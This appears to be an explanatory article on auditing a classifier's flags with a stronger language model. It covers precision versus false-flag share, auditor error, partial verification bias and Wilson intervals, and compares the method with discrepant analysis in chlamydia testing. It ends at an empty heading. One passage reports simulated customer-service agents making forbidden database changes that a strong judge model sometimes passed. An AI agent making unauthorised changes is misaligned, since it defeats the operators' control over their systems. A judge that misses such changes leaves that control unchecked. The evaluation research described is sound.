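# Using a stronger language model to audit another model's classifications

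## What a second model's audit measures

A classifier is any automatic system that sorts items into positives and negatives, such as a static analyser, which scans source code for likely bugs, or a language model prompted to find invented facts in another model's answers. A language model that grades or classifies another model's output is called a judge, and a judge can itself be the classifier being checked. The items a classifier marks as positive are its flags. Some flags are wrong, and anyone relying on the classifier wants to know how many. Traditionally, people read the flags to find out. It is increasingly common to give them to a second language model, called the auditor, which is usually stronger, and to publish its tally as the classifier's precision or "false-positive rate".

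The classifier flags some of the items in a collection. The auditor receives each flagged item with a definition of what counts as a positive and the evidence needed to judge it, such as the surrounding code or the source document that an answer had to follow. It labels each flag "true positive" or "false positive", usually with a few sentences of reasons, and a script counts the labels. If the auditor labels 600 of 1,000 flags as true positives, the reported precision is 60%.

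*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly elaborate audit in which the classifiers were AI systems that write referee reports on scientific papers, and the flags were the errors those reports alleged. One model extracted the definite allegations from each report. Panels of two or three models from different companies, given the paper or its cited sources, ruled on the alleged citation errors and general faults, while algebra software and short programs checked the mathematics and the numbers. The audit labeled each allegation a confirmed issue, a false positive or "ambiguous", a third label that many audits don't use.

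People use a stronger model to audit another model's classifications mostly to save labour. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied alarms from Tencent's in-house static analyser. Tencent staff said that checking one alarm takes about ten minutes, that a second reader checks any alarm the first dismisses, and that a single scan can produce hundreds of alarms. The language models tested took 2 to 110 seconds and cost 0.1 to 12 cents per alarm. Qualified readers are also scarce. To get trustworthy labels for 1,200 model answers, mostly to business and finance questions, *No Free Labels* (2025) needed three analysts with finance degrees for every answer, and experts spent about an hour writing each new question.

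The same work found that models grade badly on questions they could not answer themselves, which is a reason to choose a strong auditor. GPT-4o's agreement with the human analysts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, dropped from 0.78 to 0.14 when it graded against its own answers on questions it could not answer. A weak judge is therefore unreliable when grading a stronger model, and it becomes less reliable as the gap widens. But a small model with a correct, human-written answer in its prompt could grade better than GPT-4o without one, so the evidence an auditor is given may matter as much as its strength.

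### The two-by-two table

The usual measures of a classifier come from a table that counts items by the classifier's decision and their true label. For example, in a collection of 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are truly positive, a classifier might catch 900 of the positives and wrongly flag 990 of the other items.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
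| Not flagged | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

"Truly" here means according to the reference label, which the scorer treats as correct. The base rate is the share of all items that are truly positive, which is 1% here. The other measures differ only in which cell is the numerator and which total is the denominator.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
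| Sensitivity | share of truly positive items that the classifier flags | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Specificity | share of truly negative items that it leaves unflagged | 98,010 / 99,000 | 99% |
| False-positive rate | share of truly negative items that it flags | 990 / 99,000 | 1% |
| Precision | share of flags that are right | 900 / 1,890 | 47.6% |
| False-flag share | share of flags that are wrong | 990 / 1,890 | 52.4% |

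The false-positive rate and the false-flag share use the same 990 errors as their numerator, but the first is 1% and the second is 52%. The false-positive rate divides the errors by all the negatives in the collection, so it measures how often the classifier wrongly flags a negative item. The false-flag share (statisticians call it the false discovery proportion) is the fraction of flagged items that a reviewer will find were flagged wrongly. It divides the errors by the number of flags and always equals one minus precision.

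An audit of flags estimates the false-flag share. It cannot give the false-positive rate without the number of truly negative items, nearly all of which are unflagged and unread. Authors nevertheless call the false-flag share a false-positive rate. Du and colleagues, for example, report a "false positive rate" of 76% for the Tencent analyser, because 328 of their 433 alarms were false. The share of harmless code that the analyser flags must be far smaller, but it cannot be calculated from their data.

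Zubeldia and colleagues also define their false-positive rate as the share of flags that are false, which can make a prompt that produces fewer false flags look more prone to them. They gave GPT-5.5 two prompts for reviewing machine-learning papers. With a one-sentence prompt it raised 131 flags, 12 of them false. With a long, structured prompt it raised 69 flags, 9 of them false. The false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13% despite the drop in false flags, because the longer prompt had mostly removed flags of a kind that were rarely wrong.

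What ties the two measures together is the base rate. Writing b for the base rate, precision is

sensitivity × b / (sensitivity × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b)).

The precision of the classifier in the example changes with the base rate, even though the classifier stays the same. If 10% of the items are truly positive, precision is 91%. If only 0.1% are, precision is 8%, because the classifier makes 90 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. The University of Pennsylvania's *The accuracy of yes/no classification* warns that readers cannot recover the base rate from a two-by-two table that contains only percentages.

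*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows this effect in real data. A small language model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat compared the labels with a field that employers had filled in. In the tenth of the postings where remote jobs were rarest, the model flagged 10 of 3,502 non-remote postings as remote, a false-positive rate of 0.3%. But it flagged only 26 postings there in total, so 38% of its flags were wrong. In the tenth where remote jobs were most common, its false-positive rate was about eight times higher, at 2.3%, but only 7% of its flags were wrong.

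The effect becomes extreme at the scale of the web. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) repeats an earlier calculation about software that searches web text for documents in a rare language. The software has 99% precision on test data with equal numbers of positives and negatives. When it searches 100 billion documents, of which 10,000 are in the language, it finds 9,900 of those 10,000. But with a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand, it also wrongly flags 10 million documents that aren't in the language.

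When the thing being counted is rare, missed items distort the count much less than wrongly admitted ones. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts the scientific papers that adapt large AI models to their own purposes, a fraction of a percent of the total. Missing 5% of these papers would lower the count by only 5%. Wrongly admitting 5% of the papers that merely cite a model or use it unmodified, a group about twelve times as large, would raise it by about 60%.

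### When the auditor makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the true labels are known, but an audit provides only the auditor's labels, and the auditor has its own sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the auditor reads all 1,890 flags and recognises 95% of the right flags as right and 70% of the wrong flags as wrong.

| | Auditor confirms | Auditor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 855 | 45 | 900 |
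| Wrong flags | 297 | 693 | 990 |
| All flags | 1,152 | 738 | 1,890 |

The auditor confirms 1,152 flags and rejects 738, so precision appears to be 61% when it is really 47.6%. Dividing the 738 rejections by the roughly 99,000 negatives gives an apparent false-positive rate of about 0.75%, when the true rate is 1%. Both estimates make the classifier look better than it is because the auditor wrongly confirms 297 flags and wrongly rejects only 45. Auditing ten times as many flags would reduce the uncertainty around the 61% estimate without bringing it closer to the true precision.

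Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the general relation for judges that grade answers, and it carries over directly to auditors that grade flags. A confirmation can come about in two ways, from a right flag that the auditor recognises or from a wrong flag that it lets through. Adding the two and rearranging gives

apparent precision = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true precision + (1 − specificity),

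where the sensitivity and specificity are the auditor's. For the auditor in the example the multiplier is 0.65 and the constant is 0.30. Even if every single flag were wrong, this auditor would report a precision of 30%, and if every flag were right it would report 95%. A real improvement of ten points in the classifier would show up as six and a half. The two errors balance only when true precision is about 86%. Below that the audit flatters the classifier, and above it the audit is too harsh. (Given a human-labelled sample, meaning a random subset that people have labelled, one can estimate the auditor's error rates and run the formula backwards.)

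The Tencent results suggest that these figures are realistic even for a capable model. Du and colleagues had human verdicts on all 433 alarms, so they could measure how well each language model sorted them. Claude Opus 4 with a basic prompt recognised 83% of the real bugs but only 26% of the false alarms. If Tencent had used it as an auditor, it would have confirmed about 76% of the alarms, whereas the human reviewers confirmed 24%. With those error rates, the multiplier in the formula is 0.09. The precision reported from an uncorrected count would therefore fall between 74% and 83% whatever share of the alarms were real, so readers could learn almost nothing about the analyser from it.

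The same model did far better as part of a method that first used static analysis to work out the conditions a program would have to meet to reach the suspected bug. It then correctly identified 88% of the real bugs and 94% of the false alarms, and simply counting the alarms it labelled real would have given a precision of about 26%, close to the true figure. The same auditor model could therefore produce a published precision of either 76% or 26% from the same alarms, and a reader who knew only the model's name could not tell which figure was accurate.

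### What reading the flags leaves out

The audit doesn't cover the 100 positives that the classifier missed, because the auditor saw only the flagged items. If the collection had held 5,000 true positives instead of 1,000, and the classifier had still caught 900 and wrongly flagged 990, its sensitivity would have been 18% instead of 90%. The auditor's report would have been the same, because the mix of correct and incorrect flags would not have changed.

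Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that when only patients with a positive first test get the definitive one, the first test's sensitivity is overestimated, because few missed cases are found, and its specificity is underestimated. If no patient with a negative result gets the definitive test, every known case is one that the first test caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

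Misses can matter more than wrong flags. The classifier used on Farahat's job postings was highly precise, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, which a check of its flags alone would not have revealed. The jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. This was apparently because it caught remote work announced at the top of a short posting but overlooked it when a long posting mentioned it once, and long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs. An estimate of the pay gap between remote and on-site work based on these labels was nearly 40% too low. Removing the misses eliminated that error, while removing the wrong flags left it unchanged.

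The obvious remedy is to audit some unflagged items too, but this is difficult when the base rate is low. Suppose we draw 2,000 items at random from the 98,110 that the classifier did not flag. About 2 of them are truly positive. Suppose also that the auditor's specificity is 99% this time, which is generous but plausible because most unflagged items are easy negatives. The auditor will wrongly label about 20 of the other 1,998 items positive, so it will report about 22 misses, of which 2 are real. Scaled up to all the unflagged items, that gives an estimate of nearly 1,100 missed positives instead of 100, and the classifier's sensitivity appears to be a little over 50%.

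An auditor with 70% specificity would have reported about 600 misses. Even a perfect reader would have trouble estimating the misses from so few positives, because roughly one such sample in eight contains no missed positives. A person could check the 22 reported misses in an afternoon and remove the false ones, but the estimate would still rest on a small number of real ones. Farahat had the same problem, since a single reading in the largest unflagged group represented as many as 300 postings. Farahat therefore sampled from every group, most heavily where missed remote jobs were most likely.

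### Assumptions behind a bare count

Anyone who reports an auditor's tally as the classifier's precision assumes that the auditor is accurate, that any errors it makes are independent of the classifier's, and that the definition is clear enough for each flag to have a right answer.

People seldom check the judge's accuracy. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or adjust it using rules of thumb, such as taking a vote over several prompts. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check their panel's decisions about whether reviewers had found planted errors, but only for one paper. No person checked the verdicts behind their false-positive rates.

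A stronger model can still make many errors as an auditor, and the kind of errors can depend on the evidence it is given. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had models of different strengths grade 120 simulated customer-service episodes that two people had also labelled. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the people 74% of the time on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, compared with 60% for a small model. But it passed 6 of the 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. When Im added the company's policy document to its prompt, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the people had found entirely correct, up from 11 without the document.

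An auditor's mistakes may be related to the classifier's, so its error rate on ordinary items may not hold for flags. Wrong flags are negatives that the classifier has already misclassified, and the auditor may well misclassify them too. If the auditor in the example recognised only 40% of the wrong flags instead of 70%, apparent precision would rise from 61% to 77%. Pavlou and colleagues make the corresponding point about medical tests, where the bias from an imperfect reference test depends on whether it errs in the same direction on the same patients as the test under study. They also warn that people who interpret the second test may search harder for signs of disease if they know that the first was positive. The same bias could affect an auditor whose prompt presents an item as a flag.

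A clear definition is the easiest of the three to take for granted. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers induced a specific false claim and recorded whether each answer adopted it, but they told the judge to flag any error against the source. Answers that avoided the planted claim but were still flagged looked like the judge's false positives. People reviewed 25 of them and found no false alarms. In 22, the answer contained another real error, in 2 the researchers' own label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. The reviewers chose these cases to understand the mechanism, so the results can't be used to estimate how common this is in general. Farahat found a similar problem. Of the postings the model seemed to have flagged wrongly, 86% did offer remote work according to their own text, and the employer's field was wrong.

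Sometimes people cannot agree on the answer either. *No Free Labels* discarded 13% of its items because three analysts could not reach a usable consensus, although the questions were supposed to be unambiguous. Im's two annotators both had the policy document, but at first they agreed on whether the agent had complied with it in only 65% of episodes. After they met, settled on a common criterion and relabelled the episodes, agreement rose to 74%. Much of the rise came from both of them answering "compliant" more often, and agreement corrected for chance was still only 0.31.

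## Language models auditing a judge of invented facts

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) describes an audit of both flagged and unflagged items in which language models filled every role. Six models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Claude Sonnet 5, answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Any specific claim about these subjects is invented, so a scorer only has to decide whether an answer makes one.

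Each question appeared in six prompting conditions. In the Neutral condition, for example, a follow-up message asked the model to reconsider. In the Confidence condition, the message insisted that the thing existed and requested an answer without hedging. Crayton aimed to measure how much more often models invent facts under one prompt than under another.

The classifier was an automatic pipeline that labeled clear answers with fixed rules and heuristics and sent ambiguous ones to a judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two other models audited the pipeline. The primary auditor was Mistral Large 3, whose labels are the reference labels below. MiniMax M3 labeled some of the same answers as a check. Both auditors used a written rubric and saw neither the pipeline's labels nor the hypotheses, so knowing that the pipeline had flagged an answer could not sway them.

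### Results in each condition

The first audit covered 288 answers, eight from each model in each condition.

| Condition | Right flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Rightly unflagged | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 27 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 79% | 33% |
| Soft cue | 7 | 1 | 3 | 37 | 88% | 3% |
| Neutral | 23 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 96% | 4% |
| Existence | 15 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 83% | 9% |
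| Confidence | 20 | 5 | 0 | 23 | 80% | 18% |
| Authority | 28 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 97% | 5% |
| All | 120 | 18 | 4 | 146 | 87% | 11% |

Mistral labeled 43% of the answers as containing an invented fact, a base rate high enough that false misses do not greatly outnumber real ones.

The 87% is the precision of the whole pipeline, not of the DeepSeek judge. Crayton reports the judge's results separately for a "stress audit" of 550 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones. In that audit, 62% of the judge's flags were right and it caught 49% of the inventions, while 72% of the flags from the rules alone were right and they caught 81%. The judge received the harder answers, so these figures don't show that it did worse than the rules would have on the same answers. Precision also depended heavily on the sample. In the stress audit, the pipeline's precision was 68% overall instead of 87%, and 67%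 instead of 96% in the Neutral condition.

### Why a good overall score can hide a wrong comparison

The overall results of the 288-answer audit look good: the pipeline agreed with Mistral on 92% of answers, and its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.916. Researchers often justify an automatic scorer with a single figure like this. But a good overall score doesn't guarantee that a measured difference between conditions is right, and that difference is usually what they want to report.

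Suppose that 1,000 answers follow a neutral prompt and 1,000 follow an insistent one, and that 300 in each group contain an invented fact, so the choice of prompt makes no difference. The scorer flags all 600 of these answers, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the clean answers after the neutral prompt and 20% after the insistent one, perhaps because the latter sound more assertive. It therefore flags 335 answers in the first group and 440 in the second. Although the scorer labels 91% of all the answers correctly, its errors create a false difference of 10.5 percentage points between the prompts.

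In general, wrong flags push a condition's reported rate up and misses pull it down. The net error in one condition is

false-positive rate × share of clean answers − miss rate × share of answers with an invention,

and the reported difference is wrong by the net error in one condition minus the net error in the other. Identical error rates in the two conditions are not enough to make these cancel when the true rates differ. They shrink the difference, just as the imperfect auditor in the earlier example shrank a ten-point improvement to six and a half.

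Misses can do as much damage as false alarms. Crayton also built a judge for conversations from SYCON, an existing test of whether models give in to a user over several turns. The judge caught 69% of the cases where the model gave in under one prompt, but only 36% under the neutral one.

Epidemiologists have known about this problem, which they call differential misclassification, since the 1950s. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show that high accuracy gives little protection against it. They simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 on their scale. An annotator that mislabeled 15% of records at random produced an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was more accurate, at 93.6%, but it missed 25% of the side effects among treated patients and 1% among the others, and its estimate was only 0.37. Yang and Wang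 also had eight language models relabel news from Russian state television. The labels from two of the models reversed the original study's finding that officials were linked more with good economic news than with bad.

Labeling errors are most likely to change conclusions about small effects. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 2,361 hypotheses on text labeled by language models. With the best models of the time, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. The share approached 70% for results near the threshold of statistical significance.

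### The Wilson interval

The error rates in Crayton's table seem to differ a lot between conditions, but each row has only 48 answers, so some of the variation must be luck. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples.

The textbook interval for a proportion is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the Existence condition, where 15 of 18 flags were right, it runs from 66% to just over 100%, which is impossible. If every flag had been right, the interval would have had no width. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that its coverage is also erratic in large samples. When the true share is 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but 79.2% of the time with 592. For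 samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also recommend Wilson's method for small tests of language models. Each condition here had between 8 and 34 flags.

The Wilson interval works backwards from the data. It contains every possible true precision that would make the observed result unsurprising, meaning that the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The standard error comes from the candidate value and not from the observed share, which is what keeps the limits between 0 and 100%. For x right flags out of n, with z = 1.96, the limits are

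(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

With x = 15 and n = 18, this becomes (16.92 ± 3.65) / 21.84, or 61% to 94%, so the pipeline's precision in the Existence condition could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

That range reflects chance variation in which answers were sampled. The calculation treats the answers as independent, although some concern the same invented name, and it treats all of Mistral's labels as correct. If people reread the 18 flags and found that Mistral had wrongly confirmed two, the precision would be 72%, with an interval of 49% to 88%.

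The same method gives a false-positive rate of 17% to 55% in the Spontaneous condition and 1% to 14% in Soft cue. Those ranges don't overlap, but this pair is the most extreme of 15 possible pairs, and after allowing for that, Crayton could not rule out chance (p = 0.16). Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in false-positive rates would take about 292 clean answers per condition, while the audit had between 20 and 38.

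### Testing the comparison on the same cases

A second audit measured the distortion directly. Crayton took 300 model-question pairs and continued each conversation from the same earlier answer with four different follow-ups. Two were the Neutral and Confidence messages. The third, Certainty-only, expressed confidence in the model's knowledge without stating that the thing existed. The fourth told the model to assume that the thing existed and answer directly. Both auditors labeled all 1,200 responses. Because every follow-up was tested on the same cases, differences in question difficulty largely cancel out.

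The table gives the differences in how often models invented facts, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Pipeline | Mistral (95% interval) | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus "assume it exists" | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

In the first comparison, almost all of the gap between the pipeline's and Mistral's counts was in the Certainty-only condition, where the pipeline flagged 147 responses and Mistral counted 127 inventions. Under Neutral, the pipeline flagged 119 and Mistral counted 120. The pipeline thus overstated the effect by 7 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8, and Crayton withdrew the claim that expressing certainty makes models invent more. The direction of the effect did not change in the other two comparisons.

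Crayton also tried to correct the Confidence–Neutral difference using the error rates from the first audit. The corrected figure was +3.2 points, but its interval, from −14.6 to +19.7, was too wide to be useful.

Better labels can't make every comparison valid. The Existence prompt in the first audit allowed hypothetical answers, so a model that described an imaginary film was following instructions. In a separate paired check, the rate of inventions according to Mistral's labels was 15 points higher under Authority than under Existence, but Crayton set that result aside because the two prompts set different tasks.

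### Two auditors and no human labels

Neither auditor shares a developer with the judge or with any of the six models under test, which removes one possible source of favoritism. But Crayton doesn't show that either auditor is better at this task than the judge, and there is some reason to doubt it. According to *Mistral Large 3*, a profile by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, the primary auditor dates from December 2025 and answers directly, without a reasoning stage. The other auditor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is newer, but when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested its factual knowledge in April, it had a "hallucination rate" of 94%, meaning that it almost always gave an answer when it did not know one. That is a concern in a judge of invented facts, though applying a rubric to another model's answer is a different task.

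The main evidence that the auditors are reliable is that they usually agree with each other. In the first audit, both labeled 96 of the answers and gave the same label to 94. None of those 96 came from the Spontaneous condition, where the pipeline's false-positive rate was highest. In the second audit, they disagreed on 57 of 1,200 responses, or 4.75%.

When two auditors give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. The 57 disagreements therefore mean that at least 57 of the 2,400 labels are wrong, an average error rate of at least 2.4%. They don't put an upper limit on the error rate, because they leave out cases where both auditors made the same mistake. The agreement does show that the rubric can be applied consistently and that the results don't depend on the peculiarities of one model.

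Even a small error rate matters for the first comparison. Mistral's +2.3 points come from 127 inventions against 120, so changing seven labels would erase the effect. Like the pipeline, Mistral could also miss more inventions after one follow-up than after another. If so, its own differences are wrong, and some of the pipeline's apparent 7-point error is really Mistral's. Crayton calculated that if Mistral's count in each condition could be off by five points either way, only the third comparison would be sure to keep its sign.

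No person labeled any of the answers for the audit, as Crayton acknowledges. The paper treats the labels as ratings, not as the truth, and every decision as conditional on Mistral. It does not claim that the pipeline's error rates have been shown to differ between conditions, or that the results apply beyond an equal mix of these six models. Crayton thinks a decisive test would need more clean answers in each condition and reference labels that don't come from a language model.

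Other researchers have compared model judges with human labels, with mixed results. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) had four models judge whether medical answers acknowledged that key details were missing. On 50 answers that clinicians also labeled, the judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. For *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of whether models abandon a position under attack, people labeled 152 answers. Two people labeled the same 30 answers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.40, about the same as their agreement with the judge (0.41 to 0.47). Crayton's two auditors scored 0.96 on the same scale. Their agreement may be higher because an invented film is easier to judge than whether a model has partly abandoned its position, or because two language models read a rubric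 more alike than two people do. Human labels would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

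## Medical tests that retest only disputed results

Microbiologists had a similar shortage of trustworthy labels in the 1990s, when a new kind of test for chlamydia came into use. The established test was culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a swab. Culture rarely gives a false positive, but it misses many real infections, and it works only if the bacteria reach the laboratory alive. The new nucleic acid amplification tests copy a stretch of the bacterium's DNA or RNA until there is enough to detect. They can work from a single copy, and the bacteria don't need to be alive.

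This made culture a poor standard for judging the new tests. When culture missed an infection that the new test caught, the result was counted as a false positive for the new test, as Johnson, Newhall and colleagues (2002) explain in *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections*, guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most evaluators tried to get around this problem with discrepant analysis, in which they gave a third test to patients on whom the first two disagreed, then relabeled those patients according to the result. Often they retested only patients who were positive on the new test and negative on culture.

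### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. The new test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the old one has 70% sensitivity and 100% specificity. Their errors are independent, so the old test has a 30% chance of missing an infection whether or not the new test catches it.

| New test | Old test | Infected | Not infected | Retested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 63 | 0 | No |
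| Positive | Negative | 27 | 45 | Yes |
| Negative | Positive | 7 | 0 | No |
| Negative | Negative | 3 | 855 | No |

A perfect third test on the 72 patients in the second row finds the 27 infections. The evaluators now know of 97 infected patients, of whom the new test caught 90, so its sensitivity appears to be 92.8%. That is too high because nobody retests the 3 infected patients whom both tests missed, so they stay in the records as healthy.

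If the third test also wrongly confirms 15 of the 45 false positives, the apparent sensitivity rises to 93.8% and the apparent specificity to 96.6%. In the last row below, a coin flip replaces the third test and "confirms" half of the 72 disputed results.

| Source of the reference labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True infection status | 90.0% | 95.0% | 66.7% |
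| Old test alone | 90.0% | 92.3% | 46.7% |
| Old test, then a perfect third test | 92.8% | 95.0% | 66.7% |
| Old test, then a third test that confirms 15 false positives | 93.8% | 96.6% | 77.8% |
| Old test, then a coin flip | 93.4% | 96.0% | 73.3% |

Settling the disputed results with a coin flip makes the new test look better than settling them with the perfect third test does. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) makes the same point about coin flips. Retesting only the disputed results can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the new test's agreement with the revised labels can only stay the same or rise.

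This makes published improvements hard to interpret. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (2010), discrepant analysis raised the specificity of a laboratory's own amplification test from 88.6% to 93.6% and its precision from 71.0% to 84.3%. Much of the increase may fairly correct for infections that the comparison test missed, but even random relabeling would have produced some increase.

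The assumption that the two tests err independently makes this method look better. If the old test had missed all 10 infections that the new test missed, the new test's apparent sensitivity would have been 100% even with a perfect third test. When the third test is flawed, a low base rate inflates the estimates further. With 100 infections among 10,000 patients instead of 1,000, a third test that confirms one false positive in three would raise the new test's apparent sensitivity to 97% and its apparent precision to 44%, when its true precision is 15%.

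### The dispute over discrepant analysis

In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Lancet, 1996), the statistician Alula Hadgu argued that the method's estimates of sensitivity and specificity are biased upwards, even when the third test is perfect. Johnson and colleagues report that statisticians and clinical epidemiologists objected mainly to how patients were selected for retesting. The selection depended partly on the new test's own results, so those results affected the labels used to evaluate it.

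Other researchers joined the argument in letters to journals, including Schachter, Stamm and Quinn (1996), in *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis*, and Chernesky, Sellors and Mahony (1998), who responded to a second paper by Hadgu in *Bias in the evaluation of DNA‐amplification tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis*. The practical case for discrepant analysis is that evaluators would otherwise have relied on culture alone. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998) compared the two and found that discrepant analysis gave only a small bias in specificity, generally smaller than that from culture alone, but that the accuracy of its sensitivity estimates depended on the conditions.

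The worked example gives evidence both for and against retesting disputed results. Relying on the old test alone makes specificity 2.7 points too low, while retesting with even the flawed third test makes it only 1.6 points too high. For sensitivity, though, the old test alone happens to give the right answer, and every version of retesting makes it less accurate.

The FDA agrees with the critics. It calls discrepant analysis "just a more complicated wrong solution" and knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements. Retesting the disagreements with a perfect third test shows which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. The FDA advises evaluators who retest anyway to report the results separately and leave the original table unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) did this, but *Clinical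 Performance of the Xpert CT/NG Test* (2022) recalculated accuracy after resolving only the disagreements. In the Xpert study, DNA sequencing matched the new test on only 3 of 11 disputed chlamydia results from urine, yet the recalculated sensitivity was 100%.

### The same design in a language-model audit

In a language-model audit, the classifier corresponds to the new test and the auditor to the third test. The old test might be a keyword filter, an earlier classifier or the labels that came with a dataset. If the auditor reads only the items on which the classifier and the older labels disagree, every error they share counts as a correct decision. Suppose that in the example above, an old keyword filter had also flagged 20 of the 45 items that the classifier wrongly flagged. Even a perfect auditor would never read those 20, and the classifier's precision would appear to be 81% instead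 of 67%.

Many audits have no older labels, and the auditor reads all the flagged items. This is equivalent to discrepant analysis with an old test that calls everything negative, because each flag counts as a disagreement and each unflagged item counts as an agreement that nobody checks. The result is the partial verification bias described earlier.

Researchers can also introduce the problem when they add people to an audit if, to save effort, they have a person settle only the cases on which two auditors disagree. In Crayton's second audit, that person would have read 57 responses and left the other 1,143 without a human label, including any that both auditors got wrong.

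The medical case for retesting also depends on a good third test. The FDA warns that a third test that is not a reference standard (the best available method for establishing the truth) provides little or no usable information about the new test's performance. A language-model auditor that nobody has compared with human labels has the same limitation.

An audit's results may also depend on how closely the auditor resembles the classifier. According to Johnson and colleagues, evaluations of amplification tests for chlamydia reported specificities above 99% when the third test was another amplification test. Evaluations that used a microscope-based third test, or culture with no retesting, reported 94.1% to 99.5%. A second amplification test may confirm more results because it detects more real infections or because it repeats the first one's mistakes, and these ranges can't show which.

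### Retesting some of the agreements

The most direct remedy is to retest all the disagreements and a random share of the agreements, then weight the retested agreements to account for those not retested. If evaluators retest one in ten of the patients who were negative on both tests, they count each infection they find in that group as ten. FDA stresses that the usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity give biased answers without this weighting.

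On average, this gives the right number of missed infections, but a single study can be far off, as with the sample of unflagged items discussed earlier. A random tenth of the 858 double negatives would contain none of the 3 infections 73% of the time, leaving the apparent sensitivity at 92.8%. If the sample contained one, the estimate would drop to 84%.

This remedy assumes that the third test is correct and that the evaluators choose at random which agreements to retest. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) found 51 statistical methods for studies in which only some patients receive the definitive test. Some of these methods allow the choice of patients to depend on recorded results, while others try to handle choices that also depend on unrecorded information. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say it is unclear whether retesting some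 agreements removes enough of the bias when the third test is imperfect.

### Composite reference standards

Evaluators can instead give every patient an independent reference test. This removes the selective retesting, but the measured accuracy still depends on which reference test they choose. In a five-center study that Johnson and colleagues describe, an amplification test called LCR had a sensitivity of 91.4% on cervical swabs when culture was the reference, and 85.5% when the reference was a positive result from a different amplification test on either a swab or urine.

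A composite reference standard combines several tests to improve on any single one. Under the simplest rules, a patient counts as infected if any test is positive, or only if all of them are. If two reference tests each have 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and their errors are independent, the "any" rule gives a composite with 91% sensitivity and 96% specificity, while the "all" rule gives one with 49% sensitivity and 99.96% specificity.

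The evaluators therefore have to assume that their rule produces few errors of the kind that matter to them. Errors shared by both tests undermine this assumption. If the two tests miss exactly the same infections, the "any" rule still has only 70% sensitivity. Johnson and colleagues mention that two chlamydia tests could both be falsely positive because someone mislabeled the specimen or because both tests react to some other organism.

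Evaluators should fix the rule in advance and leave out the test they are evaluating. If the rule includes that test, the test's own result helps determine the label it is scored against, which Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call incorporation bias. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (2019), a review of how chlamydia studies defined infection, includes an example from a 2014 study. That study compared four amplification tests and counted a woman as infected if at least two of those four were positive.

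A panel of language models that votes on each item is a composite standard, so it should exclude the classifier.

### Latent class models

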